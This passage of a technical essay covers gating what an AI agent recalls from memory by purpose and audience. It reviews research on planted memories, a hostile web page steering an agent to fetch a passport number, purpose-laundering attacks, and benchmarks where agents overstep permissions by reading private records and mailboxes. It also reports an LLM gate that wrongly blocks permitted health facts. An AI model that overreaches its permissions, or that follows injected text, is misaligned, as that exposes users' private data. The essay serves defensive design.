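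Li and colleagues tested the defence on a benchmark of attempts to plant false preferences, policies and permissions. They report that 1.5% to 6.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 10.9% to 49.8% without a defence. The agent also correctly answered at least 83% of questions about things the user had told it to remember. With a stricter defence, TMA-NM, slightly fewer attacks succeeded on three of the four models, but the agent answered at most 9.6% of such questions correctly. These levels determine whom the agent should believe, not what it may use a fact for, but the same division of powers would suit purpose labels. Fixed rules would set the starting label, a model could narrow it, and only the user could widen it.

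The tree should divide purposes only as finely as the user's wishes require. If "travel" were a single purpose, the assistant would read the passport number whenever it compared hotels. But each further division gives the gate another chance to misclassify a request and withhold something useful. A sensible test is to divide a purpose only if the user would want at least one memory used for one part and not for the other. In the hotel tree, registering and choosing a room are separate purposes because the user would want the passport number used only for the first.

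Designers also choose how much each label covers. Byun and colleagues allow labels on a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell, and expect companies to need the finer labels only where customers have a choice. For an agent, the equivalents are the whole store, a type of memory, one memory, and one fact within a memory. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) extends the model to hierarchical data such as XML documents, which are closer to an agent's notes than tables are.

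The gate should withhold memories that have no label, because almost everything in a personal store is personal. The 2004 design refuses any purpose missing from a label but leaves tables with no label unchecked, which may be reasonable for a company whose unlabelled tables hold stock lists. However, when a developer first installs a gate that withholds unlabelled memories, every existing memory is unlabelled, so the assistant can't use anything it has stored about the user. One compromise is to label each old memory with the purpose of the conversation it came from, and to ask the user the first time the assistant needs it for a different purpose. If the assistant asks too often, users will choose the equivalent of "Allow Always", as Robb did.

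### Separate memory spaces

Some software already labels memories coarsely by keeping them in separate spaces. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) lists LangChain, Mem0, Zep and Letta among the frameworks that divide memory by user, agent, session or namespace (a named partition of the store). A developer could use one namespace for health and another for a work project. Some personal agents, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, keep a single store and control only who may talk to the agent.

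A separate space is equivalent to a label on a whole table. Users can understand it easily, and an agent confined to the project space cannot recall a diagnosis from the health space. But each memory is stored in one space, even though it may have several legitimate uses. To make the need for a shower available in both the health and travel spaces, the software must either copy it or allow access to one space from the other. Copies can become inconsistent when the user corrects only one of them. Nothing is restricted within a space, so an agent with access to the travel space would get the passport number along with the room preferences.

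### Labelling by audience

Liu identifies another weakness of dividing memory by user. The same person may speak to an agent privately and in a group, and a tag with that person's name does not distinguish the two. Liu's alternative is to label each memory with its audience, meaning everyone present when the agent recorded it. If *F* is a memory, Aud(*F*) its audience, *C* the current turn of conversation and *V*(*C*) the people who can see that turn, the software admits the memory only if

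*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*).

The agent can recall a memory only if everyone who would see it now was part of the original audience. Suppose a user and her sister discuss a surprise party for their brother with the agent. The agent can recall the plan when the user is alone or with her sister. Once the brother joins the conversation, the software withholds it.

Four guarantees follow from the rule. A memory never reaches anyone outside its audience. A smaller group can recall at least as much as a larger group that contains it, because any audience that includes everyone in the larger group also includes everyone in the smaller one. If the software cannot establish who is present, it admits only public memories, since anyone might be there. Text planted by an attacker keeps the audience of the conversation it arrived in, so it cannot spread to other people. This last guarantee covers only secrecy,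 and the planted text can still mislead the people who were in that conversation, including the owner.

Liu tested an implementation on 79 invented scenarios, including attempts to pry into other conversations, contradictory evidence about who was present, and planted memories. In all 79, the implementation let the permitted memories into the context and kept forbidden facts out. The fallback to public memories worked in all 16 scenarios designed to trigger it.

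Liu acknowledges that the absence of leaks follows from the test's design. The test counts a fact as forbidden if a current viewer was outside its audience, and the software excludes facts by the same rule. A correct program therefore always scores zero, whatever the attacker or the model does. The comparison system was also certain to leak, since it returned everything. The test can catch programming errors in the paths from store to context, but it does not measure how well the rule fits people's wishes, and it assumes that the messaging service correctly reports who is present.

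Audience labels give little protection in the hotel booking. The user told the assistant all five facts in private and is alone again when asking for the hotel, so the software admits all five to the model's context, including the dispute. They are still there when the model writes to the manager, who was never a viewer of the conversation. Liu leaves the safety of such actions out of scope. A designer could count the recipients of tool calls as viewers, which would keep the dispute from the manager but would also keep the room preferences from the hotel. Purpose labels can withhold the dispute and still share the preferences, because they can allow a new recipient for one use.

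In the surprise party example, purpose labels fail instead. A label allowing "family messages" would let the agent use the plan while the brother is reading, because the label doesn't check who is in the conversation. An agent in shared conversations therefore needs both the audience rule, to check who is present, and purpose labels, to check what it does on the user's behalf. The combination still withholds some harmless information. If two friends separately tell the agent the same news, Liu's rule will not let it mention the news to both together, because the software would have to interpret the content to work out that they both know.

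### Memories made from other memories

Agents also write memories themselves, by summarising conversations or merging notes. The cautious approach is to give a summary only the purposes that all its sources allow, and to apply every source's prohibitions. Only people in every source's audience may see it. Li and colleagues apply the same principle to trust, giving a statement drawn from several inputs the lowest authority among them, even when the agent itself wrote it. Applying these rules requires a record of the sources. Liu's system keeps no such record for some summaries that combine conversations, so it shows them only to the owner.

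Strict inheritance can make a summary useless. A profile that merges the room preferences with the dispute has no permitted purpose left, because one source may be used only for travel and the other only for legal advice. Keeping those notes apart avoids this. The problem is harder to solve if the agent derived "book a room with a shower" from the epilepsy memory. That instruction would inherit the label "medical care" and be unavailable for the booking, although it reveals much less than its source. Somebody has to approve a wider label that also permits travel, and the user's explicit request is the safest basis for that approval.

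*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent may inspect from what it may keep. If a user asks whether there is a meeting reminder, the agent may need to read a notification containing a name, a place and a phone number, but it should store only yes or no. A small language model reads the user's request, but not the notification, and proposes which facts the task needs. Ordinary code then checks the proposal and turns it into a program with declared outputs, and only those outputs can be stored for later steps. If two notifications agree on every fact the program uses, the agent stores the same facts for both, whatever else they contain.

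That guarantee depends on the program capturing what the user meant. The method protected privacy in 99.6% of 1,200 test cases across three agent frameworks and completed the task in 83.3%. It did both in 83.3%, compared with 55.8% for the best alternative with strong privacy. About one task in six still failed, which is a high failure rate for routine errands, though it may be acceptable for tasks involving medical memories.

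Labels are weakest against secrets that no single memory contains. In an example from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another, and a public directory later shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. If asked for a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling. Whoever labelled the date and the code as each arrived would have had no reason to restrict either.

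The study's benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 such cases. The researchers ran them through six memory systems, with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, writing the answers. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the complete secret. The disclosure rate was 5.9% to 13.9% with recalled memories, and 22.9% when the model received the full conversations. The lower rates do not necessarily mean better protection, because LangMem, the system with the lowest rate, had all the necessary details in its store in only 60.2% of trials.

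The links between items matter as much as their contents. The researchers replaced names and identifiers shared between records with different ones in each, and compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date remained visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with the memory system A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. But the same links help an agent with legitimate work, and without them refusals nearly doubled in both systems across the whole benchmark.

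Purpose labels can keep the pieces apart even if nobody has recognised the secret. A packing list needs the date of the appointment but not the booking code, so a code labelled only for managing bookings would stay out of the context. The benchmark did not test purpose labels, but it did test a cruder way of separating memories, giving the model only the best match. Disclosure fell to zero in both systems, but task completion also fell, from 20.1% to 13.2% with A-Mem and from 18.1% to 16.0% with MemGPT.

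## Establishing the purpose of a request

A label on a memory protects the user only if the purpose given in the request is true. In the hotel example, the passport number has the label "registering as a guest". Any request that gives that purpose gets the number, whatever the assistant does with it afterwards.

Suppose an agent is comparing hotels for a user and opens a page that reads "Enter your passport number to see member prices". The user hasn't chosen a hotel, so nobody needs the number yet, but the agent requests it from the memory store and declares the purpose "registering as a guest". A designer can handle this declaration in four ways: accept it, derive the purpose from the user's request, fix the purposes by policy before the session starts, or compare the declared purpose with what the agent does.

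### Taking the agent's word

The simplest gate has the model enter its purpose in a field and compares the entry with the label. This adds almost no overhead, and the model can specify the exact step it is working on, which may be hard for outside software to identify. An auditor can also compare the entry with the agent's later actions.

In the passport case, however, the declared purpose matches the label, so the gate lets the number through. The model may have mistaken a price form for a registration form, or a hostile page may have contained instructions to declare that purpose. People also fill in purpose fields badly. Norwegian hospital staff, for example, often gave uninformative reasons for emergency overrides. Penalising an agent for giving bad reasons might improve its wording without improving its conduct.

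### The lawsuit over "treatment" requests

American health care organisations rely on declared purposes on a large scale when they exchange records through TEFCA and a similar framework, Carequality. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the networks that connect members to these frameworks, such as Health Gorilla, are responsible for vetting and monitoring access to records, and the frameworks do neither themselves. The networks must ensure that members request records for a medical purpose.

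On 13 January 2026, Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, and four health care organisations sued Health Gorilla and other companies and individuals in a federal court in California. According to The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, the plaintiffs allege that Health Gorilla enabled its customers to obtain nearly 300,000 patient records under the guise of treatment, and that the customers marketed the records to personal injury lawyers looking for clients. They also allege that the defendants hid their purpose behind fictitious websites, shell companies and provider identification numbers. Wicklund (2026) reports a further allegation that the defendants inserted "junk data" into records to make it look as if they were treating the patients.

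Health Gorilla (2026) denies wrongdoing and, in a statement of 27 January, called the allegations "unfounded and wholly misleading". In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the suit relied on facts Health Gorilla had given Epic while cooperating with investigations. Keeler (2026) reports in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that RavillaMed and LlamaLab, which the plaintiffs accuse of making fraudulent requests, filed a separate motion. In both motions, the defendants argued that Epic should have used the frameworks' own dispute process before going to court.

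Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) reports that GuardDog, one of the defendants, admitted in a judgment agreed with Epic that it had requested and summarised patient records for law firms. It obtained the records "by asserting a treatment purpose". GuardDog also admitted that it had intended to manage chronic illness but never did so. On 20 March the court permanently barred GuardDog from both frameworks and ordered it to delete the data, according to Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026). GuardDog paid nothing, and the judgment left the claims against the other defendants in place.

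Epic also accused another company, SelfRx, of retrieving over 100,000 records, but dropped those claims in June (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records. If that is true, the exchange may have had the wrong name for the requester as well as the wrong purpose.

The Sequoia Project's summary lists the rest of the case as pending and mentions no ruling on the motions to dismiss. GuardDog's admission is therefore the strongest evidence so far. The 300,000-record total and the alleged organised scheme remain unproven. Regulators have meanwhile increased their supervision, and in June the federal health IT office awarded a new contract to oversee TEFCA's rules (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*).

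GuardDog's requests gave a valid purpose, so checking that purpose against a list of permitted ones would not have stopped them. Treatment was also the obvious purpose to claim, because organisations had to answer some treatment requests. Similarly, "medical care" would attract false claims in an agent's memory because it opens the most sensitive notes. A gate should therefore require the most evidence for the purposes that give the most access.

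### Deriving the purpose from the user's request

Outsiders can influence the agent's statement of purpose more easily than they can influence the user's request. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) use the user's request to create a short-lived certificate that records what the request justifies.

A gateway, which is server software between the model and its tools, creates the certificate from an authenticated message by the user. Attachments, web pages, tool results, the assistant's earlier replies and long-term memories may help the model plan, but they cannot add anything to the certificate. Rules or a language model interpret the message and fill in these fields, among others:

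- the kinds of action the request calls for, such as reading, summarising, creating or exporting
- the records it covers and the largest effect it justifies
- how confident the interpretation is, and whether a person must review the action
- the user, session and message to which the certificate belongs
- the time at which it expires

The gateway then hides tools the certificate does not cover and checks the values in each call. If the user asked for an entry of 23.50, a call for 2350 fails. When confidence is low, the gateway prompts the user to clarify.

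Zhu and Wang treat the model's choice of tool, and even the interpretation of the request, as advice. The certificate can only narrow the permissions that the agent already has, written as

*P*(session) ⪯ *P*(static),

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A misread request therefore can't give the agent a permission it lacked. It can still leave the agent with more than the user asked for, and no rule about narrowing will prevent that. For memories, the labels would supply the fixed permissions and the certificate would supply the request's purpose.

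A certificate should also expire before the conversation moves on. Zhu and Wang propose that it expire after a set time, after a number of turns, or once the agent has completed the action, whichever comes first. Their prototype uses only the time limit. They recommend issuing a new certificate at each step of a request that has several.

In the hotel booking, the gateway could issue separate certificates for choosing a room, registering and writing to the manager. The passport number would stay in the store while the assistant compared hotels, because the page requesting it has no authority. A single certificate for the whole booking would cover registration from the start and release the number. But the chosen hotel's genuine request for a passport number also arrives as untrusted text, so the gateway must either have anticipated registration as part of booking or ask the user.

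Zhu and Wang first tested the design on 176 invented tasks without a language model. They counted a failure if the agent could see a high-risk tool that the request did not justify, or if the system accepted an action outside the request. The failure rate was 100% with fixed permissions alone and zero with certificates the researchers had written. This comparison favours certificates, because fixed permissions do not change which tools the agent sees from one request to the next. Neither system carried out an unsafe action. With the certificates, 13.7% of harmless tasks ended in a question to the user instead of a result.

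In a smaller test with a simulated planner, hiding tools still allowed unsafe actions in two of seven problem tasks. Hiding tools does not prevent an agent from using excessive values in a tool it may legitimately use. Checking the values prevented all the unsafe actions.

The harder test ran 306 trials in which real models interpreted requests and planned actions. Again the system carried out no unsafe action, but in 9.1% to 27.3% of the trials involving an attack or a mismatch, it accepted a draft that went beyond the request. The researchers then devised stricter limits from the failures they had seen and applied them to the same trials. These limits removed the unsafe drafts but made the agent substantially less useful.

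A person reviewing a draft has time to notice the mistake. Recall has no draft stage, so if certificates for recall were wrong equally often, each error could expose a memory.

### Fixing the purposes before the session

A company whose agent does a narrow job can write down its purposes in advance. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, give each agent a session policy based on European data protection law. Their main example is a shopping assistant with this policy:

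| Purpose | Data it needs | Tools that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Email address, order number | Look up a customer, give a refund, send a service notice |
| Sales | Email address, order number | Place an order |
| Marketing | Email address | Send a marketing email |

Software called C-Trace intercepts every message and tool call. It works out a call's purposes from the tool and from any further purpose the user states in the request, and identifies the kinds of personal data the call contains. It then forwards the call, blocks it or removes the excess data.

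*Purpose laundering* is the researchers' term for reusing data for a purpose that the policy never declared. If a customer who came for a refund is induced to ask the agent to export an address to an analytics service, C-Trace blocks the export because "analytics" is not in the table. Let *D* be the declared purposes, Π(*e*) the purposes of a tool call *e*, and *C*(*e*) the kinds of data in it. The call must satisfy

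Π(*e*) ⊆ *D* and *C*(*e*) ⊆ ⋃ necessary(π), for π in Π(*e*).

The first condition prevents purpose laundering, and the second excludes data not needed for any of the call's purposes. C-Trace also checks for consent and for earlier erasure requests. Only the application's own opt-in mechanism can record consent, so a message such as "I already consented to marketing yesterday" does not count.

Kahani and colleagues tested four agents that they had set up to comply with every request. The agents were built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Some attacks were generated rewordings of a few basic requests, and others began with a published attack prompt. The table gives the share of purpose-laundering attacks that succeeded in each group. Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data, examines each message on its own.

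| Agent | Attack type | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Reworded | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Shopping | Published prompt | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Airline | Reworded | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Airline | Published prompt | 90% | 88% | 0% |
| Medical records | Reworded | 46% | 40% | 0% |
| Medical records | Published prompt | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Bank onboarding | Reworded | 26% | 26% | 0% |
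| Bank onboarding | Published prompt | 90% | 88% | 0% |

C-Trace also stopped every attack of the other three kinds and blocked no harmless dialogue. These perfect scores depend on the software labeling every event correctly. When the researchers made it miss 10% of data categories, up to 12% of the attacks that would have worked without a monitor got through. When it wrongly added categories at the same rate, it blocked up to 16% of harmless dialogues. At error rates of 50%, these figures rose to 60% and 54%.

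The rate of purpose laundering stayed at zero throughout the test because the check uses purpose labels, and the researchers introduced errors only into the data categories. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the software gets the purpose wrong. Turning off only the purpose check let at most 19% of laundering attacks succeed, because most of the attacks also lacked consent.

A reviewer can read a session policy before the agent starts work, and an attacker cannot rewrite the policy through a web page. Checking an event took a median of 1.8 microseconds. But tying each tool to one purpose suits a shop better than a personal assistant, which uses the same email tool to write to the user's manager and the user's sister. The assistant's developer could tie purposes to recipients instead.

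The passport case also shows why the policy must cover recall. If the policy ties hotel searches to "choosing a room", C-Trace will block any search that includes a passport number. But if the policy allows the memory tool to be used for any declared purpose, the number will already be in the context. The policy would also have to limit recall of the number to the reservation step.

### Comparing the purpose with the agent's actions

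The remaining method is to infer a requester's purpose from its conduct. According to TechTarget, Epic argues in the filing that RavillaMed's one-sided exchange of records is unusual for a health care provider and a sign that the company was not treating patients.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, make this reasoning precise. They treat an action as being for a purpose if it is part of an optimal plan for achieving that purpose. They model planning as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score for how well the results serve the purpose. They exclude redundant actions, since otherwise any harmless extra step could count as part of the plan.

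If *V*(σ) is the expected score of a plan σ, then in simplified form a read *r* is for the purpose if it belongs to some plan σ for which

*V*(σ) is the highest score any plan can reach, and *V*(σ without *r*) < *V*(σ).

Suppose the purpose is choosing a room, and the score is the probability that the room suits the user. The assistant finds a suitable room 60% of the time without any memories and 90% of the time with the room preferences, so reading the preferences is for the purpose. Also reading about the dispute with the employer leaves the probability at 90%. The assistant could skip that step without lowering the score, so reading about the dispute is not for the purpose.

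Whether the epilepsy memory counts as part of the plan depends on what else the store contains. If it is the only sign that the user needs a shower, reading it might raise the probability to 95%, so it would count. If the store also has the note "book a room with a shower", reading that note raises the probability to the same 95% and the diagnosis adds nothing. The definition establishes only whether a read serves a purpose, and the user may still prohibit a read that does.

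An auditor can use the definition to rule out a purpose when no good plan for it would include what the agent did. Confirming a purpose is harder because the same action can fit more than one. A nurse who opens her neighbour's chart while treating him may be doing so both for his care and out of curiosity. The auditor also needs a model of the task with believable probabilities, and the ones above are invented.

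*Purpose Control* (Petković, Prandi and Zannone, 2011) describes each purpose as a process, a set of steps in a permitted order, so it does not need to estimate probabilities. Software replays the log against the process and reports any entry that cannot be the next step. In the paper's example, a cardiologist gives treatment as the purpose for opening patients' records but is looking for candidates for a clinical trial. Each access looks acceptable alone, but the replay reports it because it does not fit the steps of that patient's treatment.

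For the hotel, the process might be:

1. Read the room preferences and search for hotels, as often as necessary.
2. Choose a hotel.
3. If that hotel asks for identification, read the passport number.
4. Make the reservation.
5. Email the confirmation to the manager.

In the passport case, the log contains "read preferences, search, read passport number". After a search, the process allows only another search or the choice of a hotel, so the software reports the third entry. A replay run after the event finds the misuse when the number is already in the context. Software could run the same comparison before each read and refuse the number, but it would then need a process for every errand the assistant might do. A strict process would also raise false alarms when a user changes plans halfway, as people booking hotels do.

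Conduct can also be faked. If the allegation about junk data is true, the companies faked signs of treatment to support a false claim that it had taken place. A manipulated agent could similarly make a pointless reservation to reach the step where it may read the passport number. But this would take more actions than filling in a field and leave more for an auditor to find.

### How purposes drift over many steps

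An agent can also stray from its purpose without an attacker. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define *authorization drift* as an agent exceeding its permissions while pursuing the user's goal, without any outside instruction. The permissions cover the data and tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may continue. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent already has a contact record with all the necessary details, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the email.

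The benchmark has 648 tasks in seven fields, and each task has a permitted way to succeed and a tempting shortcut. Details in the results of permitted steps make an unauthorised step seem natural but do not instruct the agent to take it. In the hotel booking, the reservation service might return "emergency contact: missing". The assistant could then look up the sister's address to fill the gap, and then email her about the trip. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, although the user asked only for a room and an email to the manager.

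Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. These six show the range:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

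The models that completed the most tasks drifted the most, as in PrivacyPeek's tests of over-reading. Llama 4 Maverick rarely drifted, but it also completed very few tasks. Ministral 3 14B completed the most tasks within its permissions, although it completed fewer overall than Claude or the Qwen models. Most tasks could be completed without drifting, as at least one run did so for 86% of those analysed.

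The rates come from tasks designed to induce drift, so agents should drift less on ordinary errands. Some of the tasks may also be flawed, since people who checked 20 of them judged the permitted route feasible in only 70%. The models tested predate the flagship models of late 2026.

Most of the drift involved data and tended to happen early in a run, while expansions of scope and time came later. A certificate that expires after ten turns may therefore stop the assistant from emailing the sister, but not from reading too much in its first search. Splitting the agent into a planner and an executor reduced drift, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed without drift.

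The gate should therefore check every recall, including the first, against the user's original request. If it compared each recall only with the previous step, it could approve the whole chain from the reservation to the sister's address. A session policy can set the outer limits on allowed purposes, and a certificate can narrow them to the request. The agent's statement can then help select among the remaining purposes, such as registering once the user has settled on a hotel. When the agent declares a purpose outside the certificate, the software should ask the user, and the answer can serve as the trusted message for a new certificate.

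## Checking each read before it reaches the model

The recall gate has to run every time memories are about to enter the context, including when the software inserts them automatically. The procedure has six steps:

1. Receive the query and its purpose. If the purpose falls outside the certificate for the user's request, stop and ask the user.
2. Fetch candidate memories from the store. They go to the gate and not to the model.
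3. Compare the purpose with each candidate's label, and the people who can see the conversation with its audience.
4. Cut each remaining memory down to the fields that the purpose needs.
5. Put those fields into the context and withhold everything else.
6. Log each decision, including the refusals.

With the notation of the earlier sections, a memory *m* passes step 3 for a declared purpose *d* and a group of viewers *V* only if

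*d* ∈ *A*\*(*m*), *d* ∉ *P*\*(*m*) and *V* ⊆ Aud(*m*).

The order of the search and the label check affects what the agent can find. Suppose the store returns the ten memories closest to the query, and only two have labels that permit the purpose. The gate passes those two to the agent, but a permitted memory that ranked eleventh is left out because the search never returned it. The store can avoid this by searching only memories whose labels permit the purpose.

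When the gate refuses a read, it should return the same reply to the model as for an empty search. A notice such as "one memory about a dispute with your employer withheld" would disclose the secret. If a refusal leaves the agent without something it needs, the software can tell the user directly, on a screen that is not part of the model's input.

### The hotel booking, step by step

Suppose the store also holds the note "book a room with a shower", labelled for travel, and the memory of room preferences mentions a past stay with a friend. The table shows one recall for the booking and one for the email.

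| Step | Choosing a room | Writing to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing a room | Work email |
| Candidates from the search | Room preferences, shower note, sister's address, dispute | Dispute, room preferences, passport number |
| Permitted by their labels | Room preferences, shower note | None |
| Fields that enter the context | Quiet room, high floor, shower | None |
| Entries in the log | Two admitted, two withheld | Three withheld |

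Narrowing removes the past stay, which the label alone would have let through. It matters more for the passport, because the stored record may include a place of birth and an expiry date, while the hotel's form requires only a number and a nationality. When the assistant makes its separate request for "registering as a guest", the gate releases only the number and nationality.

In the second column, the gate admitted nothing for the email, but the passport number is still in the context from the booking. The gate can block only memories that the model has not already read, so the assistant should write the email in a fresh context that contains only the user's request and the hotel's confirmation. A developer could give each purpose its own model session and pass only finished results between them.

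The manager may also read about the request for a shower if the hotel's confirmation repeats it. That detail would reach the email through the hotel's message, so the gate would never handle it.

### Who should hold the gate

A developer could build the gate into the agent or into the memory system. *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems from the Mila institute in Quebec, gives three reasons to build it into the memory system. First, the information outlasts any one agent, so duties such as honouring a deletion continue after the agent that stored it is gone. Second, a user may connect several agents to one store, including agents the user did not build and cannot inspect. If the agents did the checking, the information would be only as safe as the least careful agent allowed. Third, an agent is poorly suited to restricting information that would help it finish its task, and the content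 it reads can manipulate it.

The drift tests by Cao and colleagues support the last reason, because agents took data they had no permission to use, although no attacker had prompted them. The argument about several agents matters less to someone with one assistant, but they may add another later.

The case for relying on the agent is that it knows more about the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places to check tool calls and finds the same trade-off throughout. The closer a check is to the model, the more information it has about the task, but the easier it is to bypass. Checks close to the resource often have no information beyond whose credentials are in use. The paper recommends several layers of checks. For memory, the certificate reduces the trade-off by bringing a trusted statement of the task to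 the store. The memory system can use whatever else the agent tells it as evidence, but not as permission.

A gate at the store also covers more of the ways an agent can read a memory. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about coding agents, which can read the same file with a shell command, a Python program or a module that the program imports. Judging every possible command is infeasible, but each one ends in a request for one named file. Some personal agents keep their memories in ordinary files, so a gate on only the memory search tool would miss an agent that opened the file directly.

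Putting the gate in the memory system does not make it independent. The same company may run the agent, the store and the gate, and it may want its assistant to seem as knowledgeable as possible. The user then relies on the company's good faith, or on an outside reviewer who can read the rules and the log.

### The HEAMS experiment

*HEAMS* includes the most direct test of a recall gate. The researchers used 729 invented tasks in which an agent must write to a particular person, by email in 500 tasks and by chat in the rest. Each task came with personal details marked as suitable or unsuitable for that message. They loaded the details into a memory system, which returned up to ten memories before the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote its message.

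The researchers compared five memory systems and an agent with no memory, then added a gate to one of the systems, their own prototype, MilaMem. The gate was another language model, GPT-4o mini, with a written policy. It could release a credential, a government identifier or complete financial details only if the task clearly needed the exact value, and other sensitive memories only if the task clearly needed them and the recipient was appropriate. Relevance to the subject was not enough, and the gate had to withhold a memory when in doubt.

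| Memory system | Tasks with a leak | Helpful answers | Helpful and leak-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Recent history in the context | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the gate | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The gate prevented leaks in 188 tasks but also prevented helpful answers in 35. The share of answers that were both helpful and leak-free rose by about half. By that measure, the gated system did better than an agent with no memory, which did better than all five ungated systems.

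Nearly a third of the tasks still had a leak. The agent without a memory leaked in only 2.9% of tasks, so most of the remaining leaks probably came from memories that the gate had admitted. The results varied by subject. In healthcare tasks, the leak rate fell from 61.5% to 28.0%. In messages to friends, where it is harder to say what is appropriate, it fell only from 69.6% to 53.6%. In education, helpfulness dropped so much that the share of answers that were both helpful and leak-free fell from 42.3% to 39.7%.

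The figures come from one run of each system. GPT-4o mini also judged the messages, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human judgements. They took the markings of suitable and unsuitable details from an existing synthetic dataset without validating them. More importantly for a personal assistant, the test covered conversation, not complex tool use. Each task had one recall and one message, so the experiment could not show what happens when a passport number admitted for a booking is still in the context when the agent writes an email. The gate also used no purpose labels and decided from the request and the text of each memory.

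In a separate test of 360 planted memories, a recall gate with a different policy also reduced the influence of false or hostile entries. Without a gate, MilaMem avoided following the planted memory in 40.0% of cases. Checking memories at recall raised this to 82.2%, and checking them at storage as well raised it to 88.6%. The researchers developed both policies using examples from the benchmark, so the gate might do worse against new attacks.

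### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

A gate that compares labels by a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can predict that answer. Its mistakes come from wrong labels or a wrong purpose. A gate that relies on a language model can handle unlabelled memories, but may misapply even a simple instruction.

In another *HEAMS* test, the researchers wrote 96 one-sentence facts in twelve categories, and twelve policies, such as "Do not retain the user's health information," that each prohibited keeping one category. They tested GPT-4o mini on every fact under every policy. It blocked 81 of the 96 prohibited combinations, but also 164 of the 1,056 permitted ones.

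The mistaken refusals were concentrated in sensitive subjects. The model blocked health facts in 44 of the 88 cases where the user had prohibited something else, and government identifiers in 62 of 88. It seems to have reacted to how sensitive a fact looked. It made at least one error on each of the twelve policies. A fixed rule would have made no mistakes if every fact had been labelled with the correct category, but somebody would have had to assign those categories. The test concerned storing memories, so the error rates for recall may differ.

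In *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026), a language model describes each candidate memory, stating for example whether it is a preference or an unverified belief and whom it concerns. Ordinary code then uses those descriptions to decide what may enter the context. In one version, the model first splits a memory into parts. "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference, which may be useful in a recommendation, and a factual claim, which may be false. The code can then admit one part and withhold the other, so a memory stored as free text doesn't have to be admitted whole.

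They tested both versions on 1,200 questions of four kinds. Without a gate, 46.2% of answers failed. The gate that judged whole memories reduced this to 39.5%, and the gate that split them reduced it to 37.4%. The largest gain was on factual questions where a user's stored preference might distort the answer. On those, the gate that split memories reduced failures from 45.2% to 20.4%.

This gain came partly from which memories the gate admitted, not only from admitting fewer. In a further comparison on the factual questions, each method admitted the same number of memories. Answers failed in 23.3% of cases with the splitting gate's choices, 31.7% with random choices, and 44.3% with the most relevant memories. Choosing by relevance was worse than choosing at random because a preference that distorts an answer is usually on the same subject as the question. On a second set of questions, however,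 the gate's choices had no significant advantage.

Both gates also withheld useful memories. Failures to apply a helpful preference rose from 14.7% to 20.0% with splitting and to 22.3% without it. Before the test, Liu and Ding had required the splitting version to reduce overall failures by at least ten percentage points and lose no more than three points of accuracy on any kind of question. It met neither condition, reducing failures by 8.8 points and losing 6.0 points of accuracy. In a separate test of finer distinctions, such as a preference that applies to one person but not another, decisions based on the model's descriptions denied only 8% of the memory units that should have been restricted. All these tests measured answers to questions and involved no tool calls.

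Rules are also faster, because a check by a language model can add most of a second. *HEAMS* leaves the overhead of its gate out of its reported totals. A developer can limit the delay by judging all the candidates in one call, as Liu and Ding do, but automatic insertion would still add a delay to every turn.

The better design applies the labels first, then lets a model remove more memories but not add any. A mistake by the model can then make the assistant less helpful, but cannot release the dispute with the employer to a work email. The model's check is most useful where labels are coarse. For example, it can detect that a memory labelled for travel describes a trip to a clinic. The model should run in its own context without tools, because it reads the memories that the gate is meant to restrict, and some of them may contain planted instructions.

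### Letting the agent read and checking what it sends

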